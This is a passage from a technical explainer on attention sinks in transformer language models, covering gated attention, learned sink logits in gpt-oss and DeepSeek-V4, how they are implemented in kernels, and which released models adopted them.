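If attention heads form sinks because softmax gives them no other way to contribute nothing, a gate that can shut off each head's output should make the sinks unnecessary. Bondarenko and colleagues built such a gate in 2023 to make small models easier to quantize. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and several universities, compared more than 30 variants on larger models to find out whether gates improve a model by themselves. The best variant lowered perplexity and nearly eliminated the sink.

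### How the gate works

The gate multiplies a vector inside the attention layer by factors between 0 and 1:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the vector that the gate acts on, X is the current token's vector after normalization, W is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. In the best variant, Y is a head's output before it reaches the output matrix.

A per-head gate scales each head's whole output by a single factor. A per-dimension gate scales each of the 128 entries in that output by its own factor, so it can pass some entries and block others. In a layer with 32 query heads, the per-head gate computes 32 factors for each token and the per-dimension gate computes 4,096.

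In the earlier example, a first token with logit 10 reduced a head's output to about 4.3% of the average of 1,000 irrelevant values. With a gate, the head can leave every logit at 0 and needs no sink. A gate input of about −3.1 has the same effect:

σ(−3.1) = 1 / (1 + e^3.1) ≈ 1 / 23.2 ≈ 4.3%

When one of the 1,000 tokens matched the query with logit 12, it took 87.6% of the weight despite the sink. With the gate instead of the sink, the match takes over 99% of the weight, but the gate still passes only 4.3% of the output. The gate's factor depends on the current token's vector and not on the logits, so a match can't raise it. But the gate suppresses the output equally well at any length. With 100,000 tokens at logit 0, the sink would leave them about 82% of the weight, while the gate would still pass 4.3% of the output.

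As Raschka points out in *gated attention*, the gate doesn't alter the attention weights, shrink the KV cache or change the quadratic cost of full attention. It therefore saves no memory, unlike StreamingLLM. The sink disappears only because a model trained with a gate learns different queries and keys.

### Five positions for the gate

Qiu and colleagues tested most variants on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters. In this model, each feed-forward network consists of 128 small networks called experts. Each token passes through only eight of them, so about 2.5 billion parameters are active for each token. They trained each variant on 400 billion tokens of text.

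The researchers tested gates at five positions: on the queries, the keys, the values, the heads' outputs, and the layer's output after the output matrix. Most of the gates add many parameters, so the researchers also enlarged the ungated model in three ways for comparison. Perplexity in the table is an average over several kinds of held-out text, including code, mathematics and law.

| Change to the model | Added parameters, in millions | Perplexity | MMLU |
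|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79% |
| 8 key-value heads instead of 4 | 50 | 5.979 | 59.78% |
| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201 | 5.953 | 58.45% |
| 4 more experts | 400 | 5.964 | 58.84% |
| Gate on queries | 201 | 5.981 | 58.74% |
| Gate on keys | 25 | 6.016 | 59.18% |
| Gate on values | 25 | 5.820 | 59.17% |
| Gate on head outputs, per dimension | 201 | 5.761 | 60.82% |
| Gate on head outputs, per head | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.05% |
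| Gate on the layer's final output | 100 | 6.017 | 59.41% |

The per-head gate achieves nearly 90% of the per-dimension gate's improvement in perplexity, although it adds only about 0.01% to the model's size. Four extra experts add 250 times as many parameters but improve perplexity only about a quarter as much, so extra capacity can't explain the gain. The gates add less than 2% to the running time.

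Benchmark scores are less uniform. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the per-dimension gate raised the score from 52.92% to 55.27%. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, the model with this gate scored 62.20%, while the model with four more experts scored 63.19%. Qiu and colleagues report one result for each variant, with no spread over repeated runs, so small differences between the better gates may be due to chance.

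The failures at the other positions make sense if the aim is to let individual heads contribute nothing. A gate on queries or keys can change only the logits, so the attention weights still add up to one. A gate on the layer's final output acts after the output matrix has combined the heads, so it cannot shut off just one of them.

### Training runs that failed without the gate

The second set of experiments used dense models with 1.7 billion parameters, all of which are active for every token. Qiu and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward networks of the gated models so that they had the same number of parameters as the ungated ones. The table gives perplexity with and without a per-dimension gate. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.

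| Layers | Training tokens | Highest learning rate | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 400 billion | 0.0040 | 7.499 | 7.404 |
| 28 | 3.5 trillion | 0.0045 | 6.180 | 6.130 |
| 48 | 400 billion | 0.0040 | 7.421 | 7.288 |
| 48 | 400 billion | 0.0080 | 9.195 | 7.325 |
| 48 | 1 trillion | 0.0053 | 7.363 | 7.101 |
| 48 | 1 trillion | 0.0080 | diverged | 7.078 |

At a learning rate of 0.008, one ungated model performed far worse than at the lower rate, and the other diverged. Both gated models trained successfully. The gate also removed most of the sudden jumps in loss during the 3.5-trillion-token run.

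At settings where both versions train well, the gate's advantage is modest. In the 28-layer model, it was 0.095 after 400 billion tokens and 0.050 after 3.5 trillion. Part of the benefit may fade with longer training, although those runs also differed in learning rate and batch size. Most of the experiments used settings tuned for the ungated model, which probably put the gated one at a slight disadvantage.

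The higher learning rate mainly improved benchmark scores. In the gated models trained on a trillion tokens, raising the rate from 0.0053 to 0.008 barely changed perplexity but increased the GSM8K score from 36.69% to 39.73%.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the gate stabilizes training by reducing massive activations. In the 15-billion-parameter model, the largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94. Developers often train models in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which larger numbers have larger rounding errors. Neighbouring BF16 numbers are 8 apart near 1,053 but only 0.5 apart near 94.

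Qiu and colleagues concluded that large values in the residual stream are not the only cause of instability. They limited the outputs of all attention layers and feed-forward networks to a range of ±300, and then ±100, before adding them to the residual stream. Training still failed to converge properly at a learning rate of 0.008. Normalizing those outputs instead restored convergence, but the perplexity of 7.407 was hardly better than the 7.421 of the ordinary model at half the learning rate.

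### Which gates remove the sink

In the ungated 15-billion-parameter model, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers. With the per-dimension gate on head outputs, it received 4.8%. In layer 21, where the sink was especially strong, its share fell from 83% to 4%.

The first token still receives 4.8% of attention on average, compared with about 0.2% if attention were spread evenly over the training length of 4,096 tokens, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result in calling such models "attention-sink-free". The low share still matters for streaming, because evicting the first token changes a head's output less. If the token's value is near zero, evicting it makes the output about 1.9 times as large when it holds 46.7% of the head's weight, but only 1.05 times as large when it holds 4.8%. A sliding-window cache might therefore work without keeping the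 first tokens, though Qiu and colleagues did not test this, and individual heads may depend on the first token more than the average suggests.

Qiu and colleagues also measured the average size of the entries in the heads' outputs. In the gated model it was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, which is close to the size in the ungated model. The ungated heads' contributions are evidently small too, and the researchers suggest that gates and sinks may both filter out irrelevant information. This is good evidence for the no-op account.

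To find out what a gate needs in order to replace the sink, they restricted it in several ways:

| Gate | Average factor | Largest activation | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On head outputs, per dimension | 0.116 | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| On head outputs, per head | 0.172 | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On head outputs, same factors for all heads | 0.271 | 286 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
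| On values, per dimension | 0.221 | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On head outputs, same factors for all tokens | 0.335 | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| On head outputs, factors between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

Only the first two gates can turn each head off separately at each token. If all heads share the same factors, the gate can't turn off one head while leaving another on. A gate with the same factors for all tokens can't turn a head off at only some of them, and one whose factors never fall below 0.5 can at most halve the output. In each of these cases, a head still needs a sink when it has nothing to add.

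A gate on values fails for a different reason. Its factors depend on the token that supplies the value, not on the token that the head is updating. The gate can suppress an uninformative token's value for every later token, but it can't turn off the head's output for just one of them.

All four restricted gates improve perplexity but leave much of the sink in place. The gate with factors between 0.5 and 1 achieves almost half of the full gate's improvement with practically no effect on the sink. The gate with shared factors achieves about 85% of the improvement, and the first token still receives 30.1% of the attention. In Qiu and colleagues' measurements, shared gates and value gates reduce attention to the first token by about a third, although they write that these gates do not reduce it.

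The value gate reduces the largest activation almost as much as the best gate does, but the first token receives six times as much attention as it does with the best gate. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a sink doesn't require massive activations. In an experiment by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, removing the massive activation from Llama-3-8B did remove its sinks, but that model had already been trained to depend on the activation. A model trained with a value gate can learn to form its sink in another way.

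*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* proposes that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the others. That would fit the value gate's results. The gate can shut off the sink token's value directly, which would make the massive activation less necessary, but heads would still need somewhere to put their attention.

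In the final version of the paper, presented at NeurIPS 2025, Qiu and colleagues add that the gate also reduces massive activations. According to the abstract, they found the gate on head outputs most effective, and the Qwen3-Next models use it.

### Non-linearity and sparsity

Qiu and colleagues attribute the better predictions to two properties of the gate. One is sparsity, meaning most of the factors are close to zero. The gates with the lowest average factors also have the lowest perplexity, although this is only a correlation across a handful of models. The gate also does not simply shrink all values equally. When they multiplied the head outputs by the average factor instead of the actual factors, fewer of the resulting values were close to zero.

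The other property is non-linearity. Only a weighted average separates a head's value matrix, W_V, from its part of the output matrix, W_O. The two therefore act as a single matrix on each token's vector xⱼ:

output at position i = Σ aᵢⱼ xⱼ (W_V W_O)

The combined matrix W_V W_O has a rank of at most 128, the length of a value vector, so a head can pass on at most 128 independent combinations of the entries in a token's vector. A non-linear step between W_V and W_O keeps the two from merging into a single matrix and lets the layer represent more functions. Gates on values and on head outputs are both applied between these matrices. A gate on the layer's final output comes after W_O, which Qiu and colleagues think is why it had no effect.

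They tested the idea by applying other operations to the head outputs, including SiLU (x × σ(x)), a smooth non-linear function common in feed-forward networks.

| Operation on each head's output | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 6.026 |
| Apply SiLU | 5.975 |
| Add a linear function of the current token's vector | 5.882 |
| Normalize to a standard size | 5.847 |
| Add the SiLU of a linear function of the current token's vector | 5.821 |
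| Multiply by a sigmoid gate | 5.761 |

Normalization adds almost no parameters but still produces about two thirds of the gate's improvement. It also makes it harder for heads to contribute nothing, because it enlarges small outputs. Attention can therefore be improved in ways other than letting heads abstain, which agrees with the experiment by Li and colleagues in which normalized heads had a lower loss.

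The case for non-linearity is weaker than Qiu and colleagues suggest. Adding a linear function of the current token introduces no non-linearity, yet it achieves about 70% of the improvement of the version with SiLU and does better than SiLU alone. The extra parameters probably don't explain this, since adding 201 million parameters as query heads only reduced perplexity to 5.953.

The gate with the same factors for all tokens can't let the model represent anything new, because its factors are constants once training ends and W_O could do the same multiplication by itself. Qiu and colleagues say that its improvement, from 6.026 to 5.917, is probably due to non-linearity, but multiplying by a constant is linear. The benefit must come from an effect on the course of training, or from chance, and the same could be true of part of the improvement from the other gates.

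### Long texts

The largest differences appeared when Qiu and colleagues extended the models to longer texts. They took the two 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, slowed the rotations of their position encoding, and trained them on another 80 billion tokens, in texts 32,000 tokens long. They then used YaRN, which adjusts the rotations again, to extend the models to 128,000 tokens without further training. The table gives scores on RULER, a set of artificial tasks that test how well a model uses texts of different lengths.

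| Text length, in tokens | No gate, before YaRN | Gate, before YaRN | No gate, after YaRN | Gate, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 8,000 | 85.88 | 87.11 | 71.52 | 80.01 |
| 16,000 | 83.15 | 84.61 | 61.23 | 76.74 |
| 32,000 | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Before YaRN, the gated model leads by less than two points at every length, and by 0.27 points at 32,000 tokens. Qiu and colleagues infer that sinks may do no harm at lengths a model was trained on. After YaRN, both models get worse even at lengths they could handle before. At 32,000 tokens, the ungated model loses 41.6 points and the gated model loses 6.9. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model leads by 27 points.

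Their tentative explanation is that an ungated model uses sinks to regulate its attention, and the sinks don't adapt when YaRN changes the rotations. In the 1,000-token example, if YaRN lowered the first token's logit from 10 to 8, the weight on the irrelevant tokens would rise from 4.3% to about 25%, and the head's output would become nearly six times as large. The gate's input comes from the current token's vector without any rotation, so YaRN doesn't affect it directly.

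Qiu and colleagues did not measure what happened to the sinks after YaRN, and they acknowledge having no rigorous explanation for the result. The comparison also covers only one pair of small models and uses a method chosen to avoid further training. A developer who can train on 128,000-token texts might see a much smaller advantage, like the one in the scores before YaRN.

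## August 2025: a learned sink logit in the softmax

The gate that Qiu and colleagues tested adds a learned matrix to every attention layer. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which get a similar effect from one learned number per head. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes this number in one sentence as a learned bias in the softmax denominator that lets a head give no attention to any token. The larger model has 64 query heads in each of its 36 layers, so 2,304 of its 116.8 billion parameters are these learned numbers.

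### The formula and the released code

If b is the learned number for a head, the weight on token j becomes

aⱼ = e^(xⱼ) / (e^b + e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ))

This makes b a learned sink logit. The softmax gives it a share of the weight, but it has no value vector, so that share adds nothing to the head's output. The weights on the real tokens add up to one minus that share, as gokamoda notes in a blog post. With b = 0, the formula is Miller's softmax-off-by-one.

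OpenAI's wording could also mean that each head adds b itself to the denominator. The released code shows that it adds e^b. Unsloth's *Long Context gpt-oss Training*, a guide from a company that makes fine-tuning software, reproduces OpenAI's attention function. It has four steps:

1. Compute the logits, including the division by √d, and mask the tokens that are out of reach.
2. Append b to each row of logits as an extra entry.
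3. Apply softmax to the whole row.
4. Delete the extra entry and use the remaining weights to average the values.

Softmax exponentiates b along with the other logits, so the denominator gains e^b. Liu's *Implementing Flash-Attention with Softmax Offset (Sinks)* instead writes the extra term as a positive learned "Bias", which is equivalent if Bias = e^b. Putting OpenAI's released values of b directly into Liu's formula would therefore give the wrong result. In the earlier example with 1,000 irrelevant tokens at logit 0, b = 10 should add 22,026 to the denominator and leave those tokens 4.3% of the weight. Adding 10 instead would leave them 99%.

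The exponential form is also safer to train because e^b is always positive, whereas a plain b could become negative and bring the denominator close to zero.

### Why the extra term acts as a gate

Write Z for the sum of the exponentials of the ordinary logits. Multiplying and dividing the head's output by Z separates it into two factors:

output = Σ e^(xⱼ) vⱼ / (e^b + Z) = [Z / (e^b + Z)] × [Σ e^(xⱼ) vⱼ / Z]

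The second factor is ordinary attention. The first equals 1 / (1 + e^b/Z). Since the logarithm of Z is the logsumexp of the logits, e^b/Z is e^(b − logsumexp(x)), and the first factor is a sigmoid:

output = σ(logsumexp(x) − b) × ordinary attention

A head with a learned sink logit is therefore an ordinary head with a gate on its output. The gate is half open when the logsumexp equals b. The logsumexp is close to the largest logit when that logit is much larger than the rest, and it rises with the number of tokens the head can attend to.

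With 1,000 tokens at logit 0, the logsumexp is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. If b is 10, the gate's factor is σ(−3.1) ≈ 4.3%. A first token at logit 10 gives the same factor, as does Qiu and colleagues' gate with an input of −3.1. Softmax-off-by-one fixes b at 0, so the head had to lower all 1,000 logits to about −10. A learned b sets the threshold with one parameter, so the ordinary logits don't have to change.

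Unlike Qiu and colleagues' gate, this one depends on how strongly the query matches the keys. If one of the 1,000 tokens has a logit of 12, the logsumexp rises from 6.9 to 12.0 and the gate opens from 4.3% to 88%. The drawback is that a strong match opens the gate even when the rest of the text makes that match irrelevant, unless the query changes. Like a per-head gate, the learned sink logit scales a head's whole output by one factor.

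Because each head has its own gate, different tokens effectively use different sets of heads. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* compares this to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few experts. The paper attributes this effect to both the sinks in ordinary attention and those in gpt-oss, and uses the effect to explain head collapse, in which only a fixed subset of heads does useful work.

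Training sets b through its gradient, which MagiAttention's *FFA with Attention Sink* derives for its software library. In terms of the gate, the gradient is

∂loss/∂b = −Σᵢ (1 − gateᵢ) × (outputᵢ · gradientᵢ)

where gradientᵢ is the gradient of the loss at the head's output for token i. If the output tends to increase the loss, the dot products are mostly positive, so the gradient for b is negative and training raises b. This closes the gate further. Where the gate is almost fully open, 1 − gateᵢ is near zero and that token hardly affects b.

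### How it differs from a sink token

MIT HAN Lab contrasts OpenAI's scalar with the learnable sink token that Xiao and colleagues trained. The scalar is a learned logit that is the same for every token, whereas a sink token has a key, so its logit depends on the query and can differ from token to token.

The gate still varies between tokens because the ordinary logits do, but to close it, a head must lower those logits. For example, if b is 6.9 and 1,000 tokens have logit 0, the gate is half open. To close it to 4.3% for one query, the head must lower all 1,000 logits by 3.1. With a sink token, it could instead raise only the sink's logit by 3.1.

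The learned sink logit is easier to use than a sink token because it is a model weight, so it takes up no position in the text and no cache memory. The sinks in gpt-oss have no keys or values, although Hugging Face's documentation calls them "learnable auxiliary tokens".

Su et al. group the scalar with the learned keys and values that Sun et al. and Gu et al. added to attention heads. The scalar is most similar to a learned key with its value fixed at zero. Neither contributes anything to the output, but the key's logit depends on the query. Gu et al. found that such a key receives a large share of attention even when only a few of its entries are learnable.

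### Why it suits a 128-token window

The gpt-oss models alternate between layers with full attention and layers with a 128-token window. From the 129th token onwards, heads in the windowed layers can't attend to the first token, so it can't serve as their sink. A learned sink logit is available to them at every position.

StreamingLLM solved the same problem by keeping the first tokens visible next to the window. The gpt-oss code reproduced in Unsloth's guide masks the first token like any other outside the window, although the guide suggests that gpt-oss keeps the first tokens visible too. Because of this masking, the windowed layers can discard keys and values older than 128 tokens. In gpt-oss-120b, at two bytes per number and the maximum length of 131,072 tokens, the keys and values take up 4.8 GB in the 18 full layers and 4.7 MB in the 18 windowed ones.

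Very narrow windows may also discourage a first-token sink from forming in training. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports experiments on small attention-only models with windows of 5, 9 and 13 tokens. Sinks tended to appear on the first token when the window was larger, probably because a narrow window lets only the first few tokens attend to it. These models are much simpler than real language models.

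A fixed window has another advantage when b is fixed. The table shows the share of ordinary attention that passes through the gate when every token in view has logit 0.

| Tokens in view | b = 0 | b = 5 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.2% | 46.3% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 87.1% | 4.3% |
| 131,072 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 85.6% |

A windowed layer attends to at most 128 tokens, so the same b works equally well throughout a long text. In a full-attention layer, a b of 10 nearly shuts the head off at 128 tokens but lets most of its output through at 131,072. To stay nearly off in longer texts, the head would have to lower its ordinary logits or use something else to absorb the attention.

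### Fitting the term into fast attention code

The extra term is easy to write but took work to support, because most software uses FlashAttention, which saves memory traffic by computing softmax without storing the full table of logits. For each query, the program works through the keys in blocks and keeps three running quantities: the largest logit so far (m), the sum of e^(xⱼ − m), and the sum of the value vectors weighted by e^(xⱼ − m). Subtracting m keeps the exponentials from overflowing. After the last block, the program divides the weighted sum of values by the sum of the exponentials.

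One option is to change the kernel, the program that runs these steps on the graphics processor. Liu modifies a FlashAttention-2 kernel so that it adds the extra term just before the final division. In terms of b, the step is

sum ← sum + e^(b − m)

The other option is to leave the kernel alone and correct its output. FlashAttention can return the logsumexp for each query, which is all that the gate identity requires. MagiAttention computes a corrected logsumexp that includes the sink, then rescales:

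corrected = ln(e^logsumexp + e^b)

output ← output × e^(logsumexp − corrected)

In the 1,000-token example, the logsumexp is 6.91 and the corrected one is 10.04, so the factor is e^(−3.14) ≈ 4.3%. This factor is the same sigmoid gate in another form. MagiAttention's own kernel accepts up to eight sink logits per head, but the extra ones don't make a head more flexible. Sink logits have no value vectors, so eight of them act exactly like one whose exponential is the sum of theirs.

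According to *GptOss*, a page in Hugging Face's Transformers documentation, the library also rescales afterwards when it uses Flex Attention. Flex Attention is a PyTorch tool that builds fast kernels from a short function the user writes to modify logits. That function handles one logit at a time, so it can't add a term to the sum in the softmax. Unsloth tried rescaling but found somewhat larger errors, so by default it adds an extra entry at the start of each row instead.

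Hugging Face's Transformers library can't run gpt-oss with SDPA, PyTorch's standard attention function. Hugging Face says this is because sinks need access to all the logits before softmax. The logsumexp of those logits would be enough, but SDPA returns only the attention output, and the logsumexp can't be recovered from that.

Training also needs the gradient for b. MagiAttention's derivation shows that this takes little extra computation, because FlashAttention already computes the dot product of each output with its gradient. But FlashAttention 3 had no backward pass for sinks when the vendor Unsloth wrote its guide, so developers could run gpt-oss with it but not train it properly. Unsloth says its own version could fine-tune the model on texts of 60,000 tokens with one 80 GB processor, against about 9,000 for other suitable software.

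When several processors split the keys, the software must count the sink only once per query. If eight processors each added e^10 in the 1,000-token example, the head's output would fall to 0.6% of ordinary attention instead of 4.3%. MagiAttention avoids this by applying the sink only in the stage where each processor handles its own part of the text.

On the day of the release, vLLM (2025), a widely used program for serving language models, announced support through three kernels: FlashInfer on Nvidia's Blackwell processors, an adapted FlashAttention 3 on the older Hopper generation, and its own Triton kernel on AMD hardware. vLLM's current FlashAttention code still rejects models with sinks on Nvidia processors older than Hopper, such as the A100.

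Not all of the first installations worked. RekklesAI, a user on Hugging Face's forum, reported that gpt-oss-120b crashed because vLLM passed the sinks to a version of FlashAttention that did not accept them. vLLM's developers warn in the code for a later model, HY V4, that one of their shared attention components would have silently ignored the sinks, and they wrote a replacement.

Ignoring a learned sink logit does the same damage to a head as evicting a sink token. In the 1,000-token example, the head's output would become 23 times as large. Performance dropped significantly when Gu and colleagues removed learned sink tokens or biases from models trained with them, and the models did not go back to using the first token as a sink.

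### Xiaomi's ablation

OpenAI published no ablation comparing gpt-oss with an otherwise identical model that lacks the sink logit, so the capabilities of gpt-oss don't show whether the sink logit helps. The best available test comes from Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters, with 15 billion active for each token. It has 39 layers with a 128-token window and 9 with full attention, and its sink logits follow the gpt-oss design. The report's formula shows the exponential explicitly and subtracts a maximum that includes the sink logit, so a large b can't cause an overflow either.

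Xiaomi compared four versions of a smaller model that uses all 32 billion of its parameters for every token. Each version trained on 250 billion tokens, in texts of 8,192 tokens. The table gives their scores after this training. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, and MATH consists of competition math problems.

| Attention | MMLU | BBH | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH |
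|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full in every layer | 57.3 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 34.2 | 9.5 |
| Mixed, 128-token window, no sink logit | 54.9 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 36.9 | 8.9 |
| Mixed, 128-token window, sink logit | 58.3 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 36.9 | 10.3 |
| Mixed, 512-token window, sink logit | 58.3 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 37.9 | 10.0 |

Only the comparison between the second and third rows isolates the effect of the sink logit. The logit adds 3.4 points on MMLU, 3.7 on BBH, 1.4 on MATH and 0.9 on TriviaQA, and nothing on GSM8K. The mixed model is worse than full attention on four of the five tests without the logit, but better on all five with it. This is a large effect for so few extra parameters, although Xiaomi reports one result per model and no spread over repeated runs.

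The model without a sink logit scores only about two points lower on MMLU than full attention, whereas Llama 2 collapsed when Xiao and colleagues limited it to a window after training. A model trained with a narrow window from the start evidently learns other ways to control its attention heads, though they work less well than a sink logit.

Xiaomi did not test full attention with a sink logit, so part of the mixed model's lead over full attention could come from the sink logit rather than the windows. It also did not test a 512-token window without a sink logit, which would have shown whether the sink logit matters more when the window is narrow.

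Xiaomi then trained the models on another 40 billion tokens, in sequences of 32,768 tokens, and tested them on long inputs. The long-input results do not include the version without a sink logit.

| Attention | GSM-Infinite | NoLiMa | RULER, 32,000 tokens | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full in every layer | 12.3 | 49.7 | 89.4 | 32.5 |
| Mixed, 128-token window, sink logit | 17.3 | 51.2 | 89.4 | 34.4 |
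| Mixed, 512-token window, sink logit | 17.2 | 38.5 | 84.7 | 19.6 |

The MRCR scores were measured after further fine-tuning. The narrower window does better, and Xiaomi suggests that it forces a clearer division of labour, with the windowed layers handling nearby text and the full layers handling the rest. After fine-tuning for reasoning, the 128-token version also beat full attention on three sets of mathematics, programming and science problems, averaging 46.3 against 42.4. These comparisons test the effect of the window, so they show that a model with sink logits can work well on long texts but don't measure how much the sink logits contribute.

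### First-token sinks remain in gpt-oss

In October 2025, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues reported that gpt-oss-20b still has both massive activations and sinks at the first token, particularly in the middle layers. This suggests that the learned sink logit doesn't fully replace the first-token sink. The strength of the sinks varies from layer to layer. The researchers think this may be because the model alternates between full-attention layers, where heads can reach the first token, and windowed layers, where they often can't.

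Unsloth also found very large activations. When it fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504, some runs failed because values in the feed-forward networks exceeded that limit. This is evidence against MIT HAN Lab's speculation that the built-in sinks prevent outliers and so may have helped OpenAI store most of the model's weights in about 4 bits. OpenAI also trained the models with the quantized weights in their final phase, which would make them more tolerant of rounding. And OpenAI's 4-bit format applies to weights, not to activations, where Bondarenko and colleagues found the outliers that caused them problems.

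The learned sink logit has no value vector, so a head can't use it to add a constant vector to its output. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues hypothesize that the first-token sinks remain because the model still uses the first token's massive activation for that purpose, as Sun and colleagues had observed in Llama 2.

Two earlier results make this doubtful. Gu and colleagues removed the first-token sink with a learned key whose value is zero, and Qiu and colleagues nearly removed it with a gate. Neither method supplies a constant, so those models did not seem to need one, though they were smaller than gpt-oss-20b.

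Unlike the zero-value key and the gate, the sink logit in gpt-oss does not depend on the current token. Neither did the fixed zero in the small softmax-off-by-one model that Xiao and colleagues trained, and that model also kept relying on its first tokens. Heads in gpt-oss may still attend to the first token because its logit can vary with the query. Text length could be another reason, since a fixed b becomes less effective in full-attention layers as the number of tokens grows. Training two otherwise identical models, one with a learned scalar and one with a learned zero-value key, and comparing how much attention the first token receives in each would be a direct test.

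## Which released models adopted sinks or gates

By November 2026, at least seven developers had released open-weight models with a learned sink logit or an output gate. OpenAI, Xiaomi and DeepSeek chose the sink logit, while Alibaba, Arcee AI, Moonshot AI and Meta chose the gate. None of these models is known to combine the two.

The table also includes one model with neither device and three whose status is partly or wholly unclear. "Softmax layers" use ordinary attention rather than linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size state. A dash in the last column means that the available description of the device does not include its purpose.

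| Released | Model | Developer | Device | Layers that carry it | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI | sink logit | all, half of them with a 128-token window | lets a head attend to no token |
| Sep 2025 | Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | output gate | softmax layers, one in four | better predictions, steadier training |
| Oct 2025 | Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI | unclear | – | – |
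| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | neither | – | – |
| Dec 2025 | MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | sink logit | in a stack of 39 windowed and 9 full layers | keeps quality up with a short window |
| Jan 2026 | Trinity Large | Arcee AI | output gate | all 60 | – |
| Feb 2026 | Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | output gate | softmax layers, one in four | – |
| Apr 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | Google | no gate, sink logit unclear | – | – |
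| 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | Alibaba | output gate | softmax layers, 16 of 64 | – |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | sink logit | all layers with compressed attention | lets a head's weights add up to less than one |
| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | output gate | softmax layers, 24 of 93 | – |
| Aug 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Meta | output gate | all 52 | – |
| Sep 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | unclear | – | – |
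| Nov 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | output gate | softmax layers, 24 of 93 | – |

### How common the devices are

The table can't give an adoption rate, because models with sinks or gates are written about more than models without them. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* states that most open models use ordinary softmax, but doesn't give a count.

Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* sorts 138 entries in his gallery of language models by type of attention. The confirmed adopters in the table account for 13 of those entries, or about 9%, counting each model size separately. Five have a sink logit and eight have a gate. The total is a minimum because the gallery has no category for sink logits or gates, so an entry listed only under sliding-window attention, for example, may still have one. The gallery also includes models from before August 2025, such as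 GPT-2 and Llama 3, which lowers the percentage.

Several prominent models therefore remain uncounted. The gallery lists GLM-5 and Mistral Large 4 under sparse attention, and Step 3.5 Flash and the later MiMo models under sliding windows, but these labels don't show whether the softmax includes a sink logit. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* lists gated attention among the differences between Meta's model and Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. This implies that the Gemma models have no gate, but they could still use a sink logit.

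Adoption can't be counted among closed models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architecture of their leading models. OpenAI's gpt-oss has a sink logit, but that doesn't mean the models OpenAI sells have one.

### DeepSeek's move to a sink logit

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists sparse attention as the only architectural change from its predecessor, which used ordinary softmax. In sparse attention, a small scoring network called an indexer picks the tokens that each query may attend to. DeepSeek added the sink logit in the next generation, along with a much larger redesign of attention.

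*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention layer, both of which merge the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one compressed entry. In compressed sparse attention, an indexer selects a limited number of entries for each query. In heavily compressed attention, each entry covers many more tokens and the query attends to all the entries. In both, queries also attend to uncompressed entries for the most recent tokens, because compression loses detail in nearby text and a query can't attend to the unfinished block that contains its own token.

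Each head applies one softmax over the recent tokens, the compressed entries and its own learned sink logit, using the same formula as gpt-oss. DeepSeek says it added the sink so that a head's total attention can differ from one and even come close to zero.

V4's design also makes an accidental sink harder to form, though DeepSeek doesn't present this as the reason for the sink logit. In earlier models, separate matrices produced keys and values, so the first token could have a key that attracted attention and a value close to zero. In V4, each compressed entry serves as both key and value, so an entry with a value near zero also has a key near zero, and its logit is about 0 for every query. It could absorb most of the attention only if the head pushed all the other logits far below zero, and softmax-off-by-one had the same weakness. A head could instead use an entry with a large fixed vector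 that the output matrix cancels, but a separate logit without a value is much simpler.

The compression also reduces a drawback of the sink logit, which is that a fixed value becomes less effective as more tokens come into view. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the smaller V4-Flash has 21 layers with an indexer that selects 512 entries and 20 layers with entries that each cover 128 tokens. The next table shows how much of a head's output would pass with a sink logit of 10 if every entry had logit 0. The table leaves out the recent tokens, which add the same number of entries at any length.

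| Type of attention | Entries at 131,072 tokens | Output that passes | Entries at 1,048,576 tokens | Output that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexer, 512 entries | 512 | 2.3% | 512 | 2.3% |
| One entry per 128 tokens | 1,024 | 4.4% | 8,192 | 27.1% |
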